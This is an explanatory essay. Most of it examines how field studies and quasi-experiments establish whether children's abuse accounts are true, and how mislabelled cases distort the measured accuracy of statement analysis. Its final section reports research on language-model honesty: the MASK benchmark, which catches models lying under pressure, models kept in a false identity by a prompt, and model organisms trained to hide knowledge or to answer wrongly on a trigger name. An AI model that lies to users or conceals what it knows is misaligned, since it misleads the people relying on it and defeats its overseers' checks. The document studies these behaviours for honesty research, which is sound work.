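Bender also asked how much a court should change its mind when it finds a feature. He divided the percentage of true statements that contain the feature by the percentage of lies that contain it, which gives the multiplier for the odds described earlier. He asked which features tend to occur together, because a court that multiplies for two related features counts the same evidence twice.

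The study has weaknesses besides its single rater, who may have known the outcomes. Perjury is usually discovered because somebody doubts the witness, so the 42 perjured statements may be the less convincing lies, and a lie good enough to secure an acquittal would not have been included. The 53 true statements often included several from the same case, so they are not independent observations. The records also frequently omit the interviewer's questions, which makes it hard to know whether a witness volunteered a detail or was asked for it.

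### How the results compare

For each of the seven rules, the table gives the average effect size of a single content criterion and, where available, the effect size of the summed score.

| Study | Counted as true | Counted as false or doubtful | Starting pool | Kept (true / doubtful) | Average g of one content criterion | g of summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender 1987 | Statement contradicts a perjured one | Objective evidence of perjury, later confession or, in a few cases, other evidence | German perjury files | 53 / 42 | 0.23 to 1.65 (range) | – |
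| Boychuk 1991 | Confession and sanction, half also with medical evidence | Denial, passed polygraph, no medical evidence, expert and court doubtful | Phoenix abuse cases | 50 / 25 | 0.86 | – |
| Lamb and colleagues | Blind raters find the evidence favourable | Blind raters find evidence against | 112 rated cases from a larger pool | 76 / 13, plus 9 questionable | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Craig and colleagues 1999 | Confession, failed polygraph or medical evidence | Mostly retraction or passed polygraph | Closed cases in Salt Lake City | 35 / 13 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
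| Akehurst and colleagues | Three of five indicators, one of them strong | Three of four indicators, one of them strong | 176 police files | 21 / 10 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Roma and colleagues | Conviction, independent evidence and expert agreement | Acquittal and expert agreement | 487 cases | 60 / 49 | 0.91 | 2.66 |
| Welle | Supporting evidence of several kinds | Retraction, coaching or evidence against | 225 police statements, 93 on sexual abuse | 40 / 20 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

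In four of the abuse studies, the average effect size of a single content criterion is between 0.29 and 0.40. In Boychuk's study and the Italian one, it is about 0.9. These are the two studies in which every doubtful account came from a case that a court had dismissed or that ended in acquittal. Courts hear the child, so one would expect larger effects in these studies if poor accounts had led to the dismissals and acquittals that researchers then used to label accounts as doubtful.

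Alternatively, courts may be good at recognising false accusations, and the labels in the other four studies may contain more mistakes, which would shrink the measured difference. The English study counts against this, because its labels for fabricated accounts are probably the most reliable of the six and its average is still only 0.34. But it has only ten such accounts, and its confidence interval runs from −0.40 to 1.08, so the true average could still be 0.9. Six studies that also differ in country, interview method and the age of the children are not enough to show which explanation is right.

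The last two columns also bear on the BGH's argument that the errors of many content criteria tend to cancel. In all five studies that have both figures, the summed score separates the groups much better than the average single feature does, so adding them up clearly helps. It helps less than it would if the errors were independent. In that case, if each feature were equally useful, the effect size of the sum would be the average multiplied by the square root of the number of features. For the 14 features in the Israeli study:

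0.40 × √14 ≈ 1.5

The actual figure is 0.82. In the English, Swiss and Utah studies, the summed score also reaches only a little over half of the ideal value. One would expect this pattern if an articulate child scores higher on many features at once, whether or not her account is true.

### What stricter rules cost

A strict rule gives researchers more reason to trust each label but leaves them with fewer and less typical cases. Akehurst and colleagues discarded 82 percent of their files, and Roma and colleagues discarded 78 percent. Some files were unsuitable for reasons unrelated to the truth of the statement, such as a child's very low IQ. In many of the others, nobody could establish what had happened.

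Courts need statement analysis for cases without independent evidence. The method could be just as accurate on those cases as on the ones studied, but the studies give no direct evidence that it is. The 66 Italian convictions without independent evidence are much closer to a German expert's daily work than the 60 cases that stayed in the study, but researchers can't use them to test the method because they don't know whether the statements were true.

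Strict selection may also make the method look better than it is. Lamb and colleagues published average scores for each level of plausibility in the Israeli study, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of a stricter rule. If they had kept only the 53 "very likely" accounts in their true group, the gap between the plausible and implausible accounts would have grown from 1.89 content criteria to 2.28, and the effect size from 0.82 to roughly 1.

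The growth could mean that the stricter group contains fewer wrong labels, in which case 1 is closer to the truth. But wrong labels could explain all of the growth only if they were very common. If all the "very likely" accounts were true and false accounts averaged 4.85 content criteria, as the implausible ones did, then 57 percent of the "quite likely" accounts would have to be false for their average to be 5.83. That rate is hard to believe, because blind raters had found the evidence in those cases favourable.

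Rich accounts and strong evidence more likely go together for other reasons. A child who says more gives police more leads to follow, and a more serious or prolonged offence may leave more evidence and give the child more to describe. Chance may also have played a part, since there were only 23 "quite likely" accounts. If the first two explanations are right, a study that accepts only the best-supported cases will overestimate how often true accounts meet many content criteria, even though its labels are more accurate.

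Small samples are another drawback. One of the English psychologists recognised six of the ten fabricated accounts. If we treat these ten as a random sample of fabricated accounts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the real hit rate runs from 26 to 88 percent. All six abuse studies have fewer false accounts than true ones, and the hit rate for false accounts matters most to an innocent defendant.

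Wojciechowski, Gräns and Lidén (2018), in *A true denial or a false confession?*, studied suspects' statements in Swedish court files and kept only those that overwhelming independent evidence supported or refuted. They still concluded that they had not objectively established the truth, because a guilty suspect may confess to a milder version of the crime. The partly true accusations that concerned the BGH's experts in the Ansbach case raise the same difficulty.

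Researchers could reduce selection bias by considering how police found the evidence as well as what kind it is. If officers find a video of the abuse on a computer they seized in an unrelated fraud case, the child enters the study whether she talks freely or hardly at all, so her account is a fair test of the method. If they looked for the video because she had mentioned a camera, the test is not fair, because her inclusion depends on what she said. The seven labelling rules treat the two cases alike, although police files would often show the difference. Twenty accounts confirmed in the first way might teach researchers more about how CBCA handles reluctant children than a hundred confirmed in the second.

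## How much do wrongly labelled cases change the results?

Even a careful labelling rule will mislabel some accounts. Researchers seldom know which ones, but they can calculate how much a given share of wrong labels would change their results.

### The basic formula

Let T be the average score of true accounts and F the average score of false ones, so that the real difference is T − F. Suppose that a share a of the confirmed accounts is false and a share b of the unconfirmed accounts is true. If the wrongly labelled accounts score like others of their real kind, the group averages are:

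confirmed group: (1 − a)T + aF

unconfirmed group: bT + (1 − b)F

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives:

observed difference = (1 − a − b)(T − F)

If 5 percent of the confirmed accounts are false and 20 percent of the unconfirmed ones are true, the factor is 0.75, so the measured difference is three quarters of the real one. If the two percentages add up to 100, the labels carry no information and the difference disappears. For balanced accuracy, the factor shrinks only the part above 0.5. With a factor of 0.75, a method with a real balanced accuracy of 0.70 would appear to reach 0.65.

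With these error rates, the true gap would be 2.52 content criteria instead of the 1.89 that Lamb and colleagues found in Israel. The effect size would be about 1.14 instead of the 0.82 calculated from the published data. It would rise slightly more than in proportion to the gap because mixing true and false accounts in one group also widens the spread of its scores. A cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify 28 percent of accounts instead of 34 percent.

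Wrong labels of this kind make a method look worse than it is, but a moderate number of them cannot make a very accurate method look inaccurate. Suppose the real effect size in Israel was 2, so that a cut-off halfway between the two groups' average scores would misclassify 16 percent of accounts. For wrong labels to reduce that effect size to 0.82, about 56 percent of the accounts labelled implausible would have to be true, even if every account labelled plausible was true. This is hard to believe, because the raters called an allegation unlikely only when they had evidence against it.

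### When the wrongly labelled accounts are unusual

The formula assumes that wrongly labelled accounts are typical of the group they really belong to. Welle's study of Geneva police files shows how much this assumption matters. Rater 1 believed 36 of the 40 confirmed accounts and 10 of the 20 unconfirmed ones, which gives the published hit rates of 90 and 50 percent.

If 8 of the 20 unconfirmed accounts were true (an invented figure) and read as well as the confirmed ones, Rater 1 would have judged 90 percent of them credible, or 7.2 on average. The rater judged ten unconfirmed accounts credible, so 2.8 of those would be false. The rater would have rejected the other 9.2 of the 12 false accounts, a hit rate of 77 percent.

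If the 8 true accounts were unconfirmed because they were thin, and the rater found only 4 of them credible, the other 6 of the 10 accepted accounts would be false. The rater would then have accepted 6 of the 12 false accounts, so the hit rate on false accounts would stay at 50 percent. The hit rate on true accounts would fall, because the rater missed 4 of the thin ones. If the rater found only 2 of the 8 credible, both hit rates would be lower than the published ones.

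| Assumption about the unconfirmed accounts | Hit rate on true accounts | Hit rate on false accounts | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 are false, as the published figures assume | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 8 are true, and the rater believed 90% of them | 90% | 77% | 0.83 |
| 8 are true, and the rater believed half of them | 83% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 8 are true, and the rater believed a quarter of them | 79% | 33% | 0.56 |

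The last three rows have the same number of wrong labels, but their balanced accuracy ranges from very good to little better than chance. The published hit rate on false accounts is too low if the rater believed more than half of the true accounts in the unconfirmed group, and too high if the rater believed fewer than half.

The audit of field studies described earlier, *A systematic review of the validity of Criteria-based Content Analysis* (Sporer and Masip, 2024), considers only the case favourable to the method. Sporer and Masip expect true accounts in the unconfirmed group to reduce the effect sizes, which is right if investigators failed to confirm the cases for reasons unrelated to the accounts.

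Average scores behave in the same way. Suppose a study compares 50 confirmed accounts, all true, with 50 unconfirmed accounts, 15 of which are also true. The confirmed accounts average 7 content criteria and the false accounts average 5. If those 15 accounts also average 7, the unconfirmed group averages 5.6, so the measured difference is 1.4 when the real one is 2. If the 15 average only 5, the measured difference is 2. But the average for all 65 true accounts is then about 6.5, so the real difference is about 1.5, and the study overstates it by about 30 percent. The measured and real differences are equal when the 15 average about 5.9.

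Researchers could learn more by recording why each case went unconfirmed. For example, if the accused died before the police could question him, the lack of a confession has nothing to do with how well the child told her story.

### How many unconfirmed accounts are true?

The share of true accounts in the unconfirmed group depends on the base rate. Suppose that 90 of 100 allegations are true and that investigators find supporting evidence for half of the true ones and none of the false ones. Then 55 allegations will have no supporting evidence, and 45 of these, or 82 percent, will be true.

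A researcher who used this group as her false accounts could learn very little. Even if CBCA separated true accounts from false ones perfectly, she would find an effect size of at most about 0.67, assuming that the groups were equally large and the mislabelled accounts were typical of true ones. Most field studies found a larger effect for the summed score, so either their rules must have kept out most of the true accounts that merely lacked support, or the mislabelled accounts were not typical.

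Nobody knows the real base rate of false allegations. The National Children's Advocacy Center's *False Allegations in Cases of Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), an American bibliography, summarises a review in which O'Donohue and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of allegations are true and some are false, but the rate is unknown. They attributed this to unrepresentative samples and to unclear or invalid rules for deciding which allegations were false. Researchers need ground truth to measure the base rate, just as they need it to test CBCA.

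Trocmé and Bala studied 7,672 investigations of child abuse and neglect in Canada in 1998. Child protection workers left more than a third of them unsubstantiated, but considered only 4 percent of all reports deliberately false (12 percent in custody disputes). So, in their opinion, only about one unsubstantiated report in eight was a lie. The others were true reports without enough evidence, or honest mistakes, and we can't tell from the workers' opinions how many there were of each.

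Honest mistakes are probably common in abuse allegations. Schemmel and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of sexual abuse allegations in family courts. On average, authorities substantiated about 43 percent of the allegations. The review concluded that deliberate lies seem to be rare and that most unsubstantiated claims come from genuine but mistaken concerns. A parent may misread a rash or a remark, and the child may never have said that anyone abused her.

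The base rate of true accounts also changes as cases move through the legal system. In a Finnish survey of 11,364 adolescents by Korkman and colleagues, 2.4 percent reported sexual abuse and 1.5 percent reported an unfounded suspicion of it. Only 14.5 percent of the unfounded suspicions had reached the authorities. Police and prosecutors then drop some cases and resolve others, and German courts ask for an SVA assessment mainly in the doubtful ones that remain. The share of true accounts is probably lower in those cases than among all allegations, but it can't be worked out from studies of the earlier stages.

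### Estimating accuracy without a perfect standard

Medical researchers often have to judge a test without a perfect way to diagnose the disease. Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by applying both to two groups of patients, provided the disease is more common in one group than the other. A researcher could treat CBCA as one test and the evidence in the police file as the other.

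She would need two sets of cases with different base rates, perhaps one from criminal courts and one from custody disputes. Six numbers are unknown: each test's hit rate on true accounts and on false accounts, and the base rate in each set. Each set provides four counts of how often the tests agree and disagree, but only three are independent because the four must add up to the total. The two sets together therefore provide six known numbers for the six unknown ones.

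In the invented example below, set A contains 80 true accounts out of 100 and set B contains 40. A blind rater recognises 80 percent of the true accounts and 70 percent of the false ones. The file supports 60 percent of the true accounts and 10 percent of the false ones.

| Set | Rater accepts, file supports | Rater accepts, file does not support | Rater rejects, file supports | Rater rejects, file does not support |
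|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 31 | 11 | 19 |
| B | 21 | 29 | 9 | 41 |

A researcher who treated the file as the truth would underestimate the rater's accuracy. In set A, the rater agrees with the file on 39 of the 50 supported accounts and 19 of the 50 unsupported ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.58. In set B, the balanced accuracy is 0.64. The real figure is 0.75 in both sets, and Hui and Walter's equations recover it from the eight counts alone. The equations also have a second solution, in which true and false accounts are swapped, but a researcher can rule it out by assuming that both tests do better than chance.

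The method assumes that the hit rates are the same in both sets, which might not hold if the children in one set are older. It also assumes that the errors of the two tests are independent once the truth is known. This means that among true accounts, and also among false ones, the rater must be as likely to accept an account without supporting evidence as one with it. That is in doubt in abuse cases, because accounts with little detail may lead both to less evidence and to lower scores.

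If the assumption fails, the answer can be completely wrong. In the earlier example, detail was unrelated to truth, but the authorities confirmed 80 percent of the rich accounts and 20 percent of the thin ones. For two sets of such cases, one with 80 rich accounts in 100 and the other with 40 in 100, the equations give the rule "rich means true" an accuracy of 100 percent. Richness explains all the agreement between the rule and the file, and the equations can't separate richness from truth.

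Hui and Walter's method is therefore most useful when the child's account had no influence on the evidence, for example when police find a video while investigating a fraud. It also needs many cases, but none of the abuse studies has more than 49 doubtful accounts.

### Accounts whose truth is known

Quasi-experiments are a more direct check because their labels are almost certainly right. If wrong labels make CBCA look less accurate than it is in studies of police files, it should do better in quasi-experiments.

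Statement analysis did very well on accounts of childbirth. Wolf and Steller's interviewers let each woman tell her story freely before asking questions. The mothers spoke for almost 40 minutes on average and the women who had invented a birth for about 21, although both groups did equally well on a verbal intelligence test. Raters scored the transcripts without knowing which women were mothers. One recognised all the true accounts and 60 percent of the invented ones, and another recognised 93 percent of each. Greuel and colleagues repeated the experiment in Bremen in 1999 with 20 women in each group and found even larger differences.

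In Niehaus's study, trained raters judged children's true and invented accounts of traffic accidents. The children were 4 to 12 years old, and the real accidents had happened about three months earlier. Although the true accounts averaged 1,003 words and the invented ones 435, the raters recognised only 67.5 percent of the true accounts and 77.5 percent of the invented ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.73. Hospital records made the labels reliable, so these errors came from the method or the raters.

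Niehaus also asked some children to retell another child's accident as their own. She built a statistical model to separate 40 true accounts from 120 invented or retold ones. It classified 90 percent correctly, and 82 percent when she tested it on accounts she had not used to build it. Calling every account untrue would have been right 75 percent of the time. Kirchler-Bölderl and colleagues ran a small Austrian follow-up with 10 true and 29 invented accounts. The average difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance, and the true accounts were less logically consistent than the invented ones.

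In 1998 Sporer, who later co-wrote the review of field studies, reported an experiment with 72 officer trainees in Scotland. Half had taken part in an overnight military exercise and the others pretended that they had. Sporer offered £5 to those who gave the five most convincing accounts. A rater with brief CBCA training recognised 92 percent of the true accounts but only 28 percent of the invented ones. Two untrained raters recognised 75 and 42 percent on average. The training mainly made the rater more willing to believe people. Yet the rater's summed scores separated the groups fairly well (g = 0.78), so they contained information that the rater did not use in the final verdicts.

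| Study | Event | True / invented accounts | Average g of one content criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Steller | Childbirth | 15 / 15 | 0.85 or 1.22, depending on the calculation |
| Greuel and colleagues | Childbirth | 20 / 20 | 1.93 |
| Niehaus | Traffic accident | 40 / 40 | 0.68 |
| Kirchler-Bölderl and colleagues | Traffic accident | 10 / 29 | 0.32 |
| Sporer | Military exercise | 36 / 36 | 0.28 |
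| Schubert | Driving test | 25 / 25 | 0.65 |

The differences between these studies cannot come from uncertainty about the truth. Childbirth is long and complicated, and someone who has not lived through it can describe it only in outline, while a trainee can probably imagine a night of camouflage and patrols quite well. CBCA works best when the real event would leave a rich memory. Sexual abuse ranges from a single touch through clothing to years of assaults, so it is not obvious which of these events abuse most resembles.

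Some of the invented accounts were also partly borrowed. For a student thesis in 1999, Schubert compared true and invented reports of a driving test, then asked the participants where their stories had come from. Only 32 percent said they had freely invented the test. The others had borrowed from friends, relatives, acquaintances or the media. Such an account is correctly labelled "false" because the speaker did not have the experience, but parts of it may describe what somebody else went through.

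Coaching makes it even harder to tell true reports from false ones. According to the bibliography, Talwar and colleagues had parents coach children aged 4 to 7 to claim falsely that they had played a second game with a stranger. Several verbal features distinguished true reports from false ones when parents had spent little time coaching, but the false reports of children who had been coached more resembled true ones.

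Boskovic and colleagues (2025) came closest to the crimes that courts deal with, although their participants were students rather than children. They asked 39 students who had been sexually assaulted to describe it honestly and 95 who had not to invent an assault. Only one content criterion, logical structure, differed significantly, and the invented accounts were more coherent. The researchers relied on the students' own answers to establish who had been assaulted, so a few labels may be wrong, but this is unlikely to explain why no criterion differed significantly in the expected direction.

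### What the similar averages show

Sporer and Masip averaged the results of the six sound studies of abuse and the six quasi-experiments in the table above, and the two averages were almost equal.

| Measure | Abuse studies (95% confidence interval) | Quasi-experiments (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average g of one content criterion | 0.53 (0.27 to 0.79) | 0.57 (0.31 to 0.83) |
| g of summed score | 1.08 (0.42 to 1.75) | 1.03 (0.21 to 1.85) |

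Circular labels are probably not the only reason CBCA has seemed to work. In the quasi-experiments, researchers labelled the accounts without using their quality, and the true accounts still scored higher. Content criteria that clearly separated accounts labelled true from those labelled false in one kind of study also tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.73). This is some evidence that the criteria measure the same thing in both, but part of the correlation may arise because rare features, such as pardoning the offender, can do little to separate the groups in either.

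But similar averages do not show that the labels in the abuse studies were right. Random wrong labels would lower the figure for those studies, while circularity and biased case selection would raise it. If wrong labels removed a quarter of the real difference and a bias towards persuasive statements added the same amount back, the averages would be the same as they are now. The events and speakers also differed between the two kinds of study, and most participants in the quasi-experiments were adults or older than the average abused child in the files.

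The averages are also too imprecise to prove that the two groups of studies score equally. If the groups are independent, the difference between their summed scores could be anywhere from about 1.0 in favour of the quasi-experiments to 1.1 in favour of the abuse studies.

The figure of 1.08 depends heavily on the Italian study, whose effect of 2.66 is three times the next largest. The effects for summed scores in the Israeli, English, Swiss and Utah studies average only 0.73. That is lower than the 1.03 for the quasi-experiments by about as much as one would expect if the wrong labels in those four studies added up to 25 or 30 percent, but the difference could easily have nothing to do with labels.

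The results also depend on how the effects are averaged. Taking the average effect from each of the six quasi-experiments and then averaging those figures gives about 0.8, not 0.57. The gap is probably because some researchers scored only some of the CBCA criteria. Schubert used seven content criteria, and Greuel and colleagues left out several that seldom separate true accounts from false ones. The same method gives 0.52 for the abuse studies, close to the published 0.53. By this method, CBCA does noticeably better when the truth is known, mainly because of the childbirth studies.

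Sporer and Masip note that most individual content criteria had slightly smaller effects in the abuse studies, and suggest that true accounts in the unconfirmed groups may be the reason. This is plausible, but the difference could also come from the childbirth accounts.

*A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (Sporer, Hauch and colleagues, 2025) has the same strengths and weaknesses as the 2024 analysis. It too included only field studies and quasi-experiments that met strict standards for establishing the truth. Effects were similar for abuse allegations and other events from people's lives. Individual content criteria did much better than most cues to lying in earlier meta-analyses, the largest of which covered 158 cues and found a median effect of 0.10. The team also proposed an unweighted mean of the content criteria as an alternative to the usual summed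 score. Sporer and Masip worked on both analyses and applied similar selection rules, so the 2025 result does not independently confirm the 2024 one.

Sporer, Hauch and colleagues also found that effects varied with the base rate of true accounts in a study. If every label were right, the base rate alone should not change the difference between the average scores of true and false accounts. Wrong labels can produce such a link. In set A of the example above, where 80 percent of accounts are true, 32 of the 50 unsupported accounts are true and 2 of the 50 supported ones are false:

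1 − 0.04 − 0.64 = 0.32

In set B, where 40 percent are true, 16 of the 70 unsupported accounts are true and 6 of the 30 supported ones are false:

1 − 0.20 − 0.23 = 0.57

The researcher would see less than a third of the real difference in set A and more than half in set B, although the method and the file evidence are equally accurate in both. But studies with different base rates also tend to differ in other ways, such as how strictly the researchers chose the cases, so a link between base rate and observed difference does not prove that wrong labels are the cause.

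### Why earlier pooled estimates were higher

Some earlier figures were several times larger than these averages. For example, Oberlader and colleagues entered Wolf and Steller's childbirth study in their meta-analysis with an effect size of 3.66, the largest in the collection. That figure came from a statistical model that gave each of 18 content criteria its own weight and sorted all 30 accounts correctly.

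With that many weights and only 30 accounts, some set of weights would sort all the accounts correctly about nine times in ten, even if the scores were random numbers. Wolf and Steller did not test the weights on other accounts, so their perfect result is almost no evidence of how well the model would sort new ones. Sporer and Masip's estimate from the individual content criteria is 1.22, or 0.85 if calculated from the averages and standard deviations.

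Overfitting of this kind may have affected other results in the meta-analysis. Oberlader and colleagues found that such models separated true from false accounts better than summed scores did. Some of the advantage may be real, because some features deserve more weight than others, but models tend to look more accurate than they are when researchers test them on the same accounts used to build them.

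Oberlader and colleagues later discovered that they had entered the childbirth data twice, once from a student's thesis and once from the published chapter. Their correction lowered the overall effect only from 1.03 to 1.01, because the duplicate was one of 56 entries. (The 1.03 for summed scores in the quasi-experiments is a separate result.)

Amado, Arce and Fariña reported the other very high figure, an effect size of 2.40 for the summed score in eight field studies with children (0.82 to 4.60). At that effect size, a halfway cut-off would misclassify about 12 percent of accounts, compared with 29 percent at an effect size of 1.08. Sporer and Masip consider 2.40 far too optimistic, though they could not identify the eight studies.

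Their own average, which excludes the weaker studies, is less than half as large. Under the basic formula, random labelling errors would have made the differences reported in the weaker studies smaller, so removing those studies should have raised the average. The exclusions also removed other faults, and the two averages may differ for reasons unrelated to ground truth. But the drop suggests that errors in the weaker studies tended to favour CBCA, as they would if detailed accounts had persuaded the people whose decisions supplied the labels.

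## How do researchers decide what a language model believes?

A language model is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and then train further to act as a helpful assistant. When a model answers a factual question, researchers can usually look up the correct answer, whereas they do not know what happened when a child accuses an adult of abuse. If a model claims that the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, researchers know without a confession that the claim is false, but they are uncertain what the model believed when it made the claim.

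A false answer alone can't show whether the model believes what it said. The model may have picked up the error from its training text, invented an answer to a question it knew nothing about, or learned facts that have since changed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, therefore define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model makes to get the listener to accept it. They argue that many honesty tests measure knowledge, so better-informed models look more honest.

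On this definition, a true statement can be a lie. About 11.4 percent of Americans were poor in 2020. If a model wrongly believes the figure was below 5 percent, but says under pressure that it was higher, it has lied even though its statement is true. Whether a statement is true or false, researchers need to know what the model believes to tell whether it lied, and they cannot look that up.

### The neutral answer and the answer under pressure

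MASK compares what a model says when it has a reason to lie with what it says when it has none. Ren and colleagues collected 1,500 examples, each about a proposition that they could check, and tested models in three steps:

1. They give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as writing a press statement for an employer with something to hide.
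2. They ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions about related details.
3. Another language model reads the answers and records what each one commits to, and a program compares them. Vague phrases such as "some people say" do not count as a commitment.

Ren and colleagues count an example as a lie if the model's statement under pressure contradicts the answer it consistently gives when asked neutrally. If its neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that the model has no belief about the matter and do not count a lie.

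Asking repeatedly removes most guesses, because a model that answered five yes-or-no questions at random would give consistent answers only about one time in 16. The indirect questions also test whether the model uses the belief. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should send a traveller there when he asks the way to the capital.

But consistent answers may only show that the model has a stable habit of giving them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt, including what the prompt leaves out, so no wording can ensure that the answer reflects what the model believes. Even a neutral question is a context that can affect the answer, although it is probably the one where the model has least reason to lie.

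Ren and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with 86.4 percent of them. They also asked one model, GPT-4o, whether its earlier statements had been honest, using a question meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6 percent of the cases that the procedure had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. This second check is weaker support than it seems, because GPT-4o could recognise a falsehood when rereading its statement without having known it was false at the time.

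The researchers tested 30 models widely used in early 2025. Among the ten whose figures they list, the share of lies ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (the correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60).

The scoring may explain part of that correlation. Suppose two models each lie in half of the cases where they have a belief. If the smaller one has a belief in 60 percent of cases and the larger one in 90 percent, they will lie in 30 and 45 percent of all cases, although they are equally dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. In a separate analysis, they left out the cases without a consistent belief, which avoids the problem.

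Comparing each response with a single proposition can also miss lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a model acting as an assistant for a church whose staff know about a rodent infestation. The MASK procedure labelled the model honest because it admitted, when a visitor asked, that the staff knew. But the model had also made up a pest control company and claimed that the rodents stayed away from the sanctuary. Smith and colleagues found many ambiguous labels of this kind, though they accept that this matters less when researchers only want to compare how often different models lie, which was the main purpose of MASK.

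### Lying or playing a part

In one of MASK's six types of example, the prompt already contains the relevant facts, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains. The researchers assume that the model believes these facts, so they do not ask what it believes.

Smith and colleagues doubt that assumption. In one of these prompts, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face calm. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini was writing fiction, not trying to deceive anyone.

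Smith and colleagues showed several Google models prompts from MASK and from real users, and asked whether they would be likely to see each prompt in real use. All the models except Gemma, a smaller one, rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than the real ones. When asked to guess the job of each prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the others.

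The experiment does not prove that Gemini thought it was role-playing when it answered the President. As Smith and colleagues concede, asking whether a scene is realistic may create a doubt the model did not have before. But Ren and colleagues deliberately avoided stock names and obviously fictional settings, and newer models still tended to be sceptical. A set of examples that works for one model may therefore give unreliable labels for later ones.

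Researchers can avoid the question of what a role-playing model believes by using the answers it gives outside the role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count as a lie any statement that contradicts the model's "default belief", the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They check consistency by asking each question five times, and they discard questions that the assistant gets wrong.

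They then had three models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. When the medieval physician gave an answer that contradicted the assistant's, they labeled it a lie, even though it fit the character. They did this because a user who reads a falsehood may be misled whatever the model's reason for writing it.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a stricter definition, under which a model lies only if it knows that its statement is false in the context where it makes it. They, too, built a set of examples by prompting models to lie about trivia, and kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. But they warn that a model given a role may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer is not a lie. They therefore use these examples mainly to compare detection methods.

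### When the prompt changes the belief

The stricter definition creates a new difficulty, because a prompt can change what a model believes instead of giving it a reason to lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and when they asked it about itself, it said it was Qwen. A researcher who had earlier asked Gemini the same question without that prompt would label the answer a lie.

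The researchers doubt that Gemini was lying when it said it was Qwen. With the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always dropped its character when they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself. When they told it that it was Qwen, it kept the new identity until they questioned it at length and gave it convincing evidence, or used contrived prompts designed to break through its instructions. But when they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, or gave it an implausible identity, it went back to being Gemini as soon as they asked. They conclude that a plausible claim may really have changed Gemini's belief about itself.

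Smith and colleagues concluded that Gemini was not merely obeying its instructions, because the "pretend" version did not have the same effect. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence may end. A model that follows instructions carefully would therefore stop when a user told it to. One of their prompts also told the model how to answer questions about its background. Companies put their own names on assistants built from other firms' models, and a model might use such a name without believing it.

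Either way, the neutral answer does not establish what the model believes. In an ordinary conversation, a researcher can find that out by asking in several ways. If the model is keeping up a lie, she cannot trust its answers and has to assume that it still believes what it said elsewhere. The Qwen experiment shows that this assumption can be wrong.

### Reflexes and knowledge trained into a model

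A model can also give false answers because its developers trained it to, without having any belief about those answers. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name was Alice. It probably has no goal concerning what Alice believes. They compare this to an opossum playing dead, which is deceptive but instinctive. Poker players, by contrast, bluff because of what they expect their opponents to think, and would play differently if they expected something else.

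Researchers can test whether a model's misleading answer is a reflex or planned deception by changing what the model has reason to think about its listener and seeing whether its answers change. Similarly, if a dog whines at the door to be let into the garden when it only wants to play, its owner can look sceptical and see whether the dog tries something else. Smith and colleagues consider such experiments necessary but difficult, and warn that a test set that mixes reflexes with planned deception may give confusing results.

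How a researcher labels the disputed cases therefore depends on her definition of belief:

| Case | Contradicts the model's neutral answer? | Does the model believe otherwise as it speaks? |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats an error it learned in training | No | No |
| It plays a flat-earther | Yes | Disputed |
| Gemini, told that it is Qwen, says so | Yes | Probably not, if the prompt changed its belief |
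| It answers Alice wrongly by reflex | Yes | Perhaps not |
| It hides a fact that it uses in other answers | Yes, if asked neutrally elsewhere | Probably |

The last row describes a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. They hope to know what the model believes because they trained it to believe it. One method is to write documents about an imaginary world in which some fact is true and train the model on them. But Smith and colleagues note that researchers who tested this method found it sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the fact is implausible. So after the training, researchers still have to check what the model believes in the same way as for any other model.

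Cooney and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most held beliefs contradicting their supposed lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green, for example, may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce the words without any belief about the sky's color.

The researchers built 13 new models. For some of these, they wrote instructions telling a model that the user was a woman and that it should use this knowledge but deny having it. They recorded how it behaved, had a second model tidy the records, and trained the first on them with the instructions removed. When a user then asked the trained model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly whether it thought the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information.

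The translation is useful evidence because the model has to choose a verb form without being asked about the secret. Cooney and colleagues used questions of this kind that were unlike those in the training. Their newer model, based on Qwen 3.6, assumed the trained gender in 78 percent of cases, and one based on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60 percent. An earlier model organism, trained by other researchers to believe that the user was female, still assumed the user was male 23 percent of the time.

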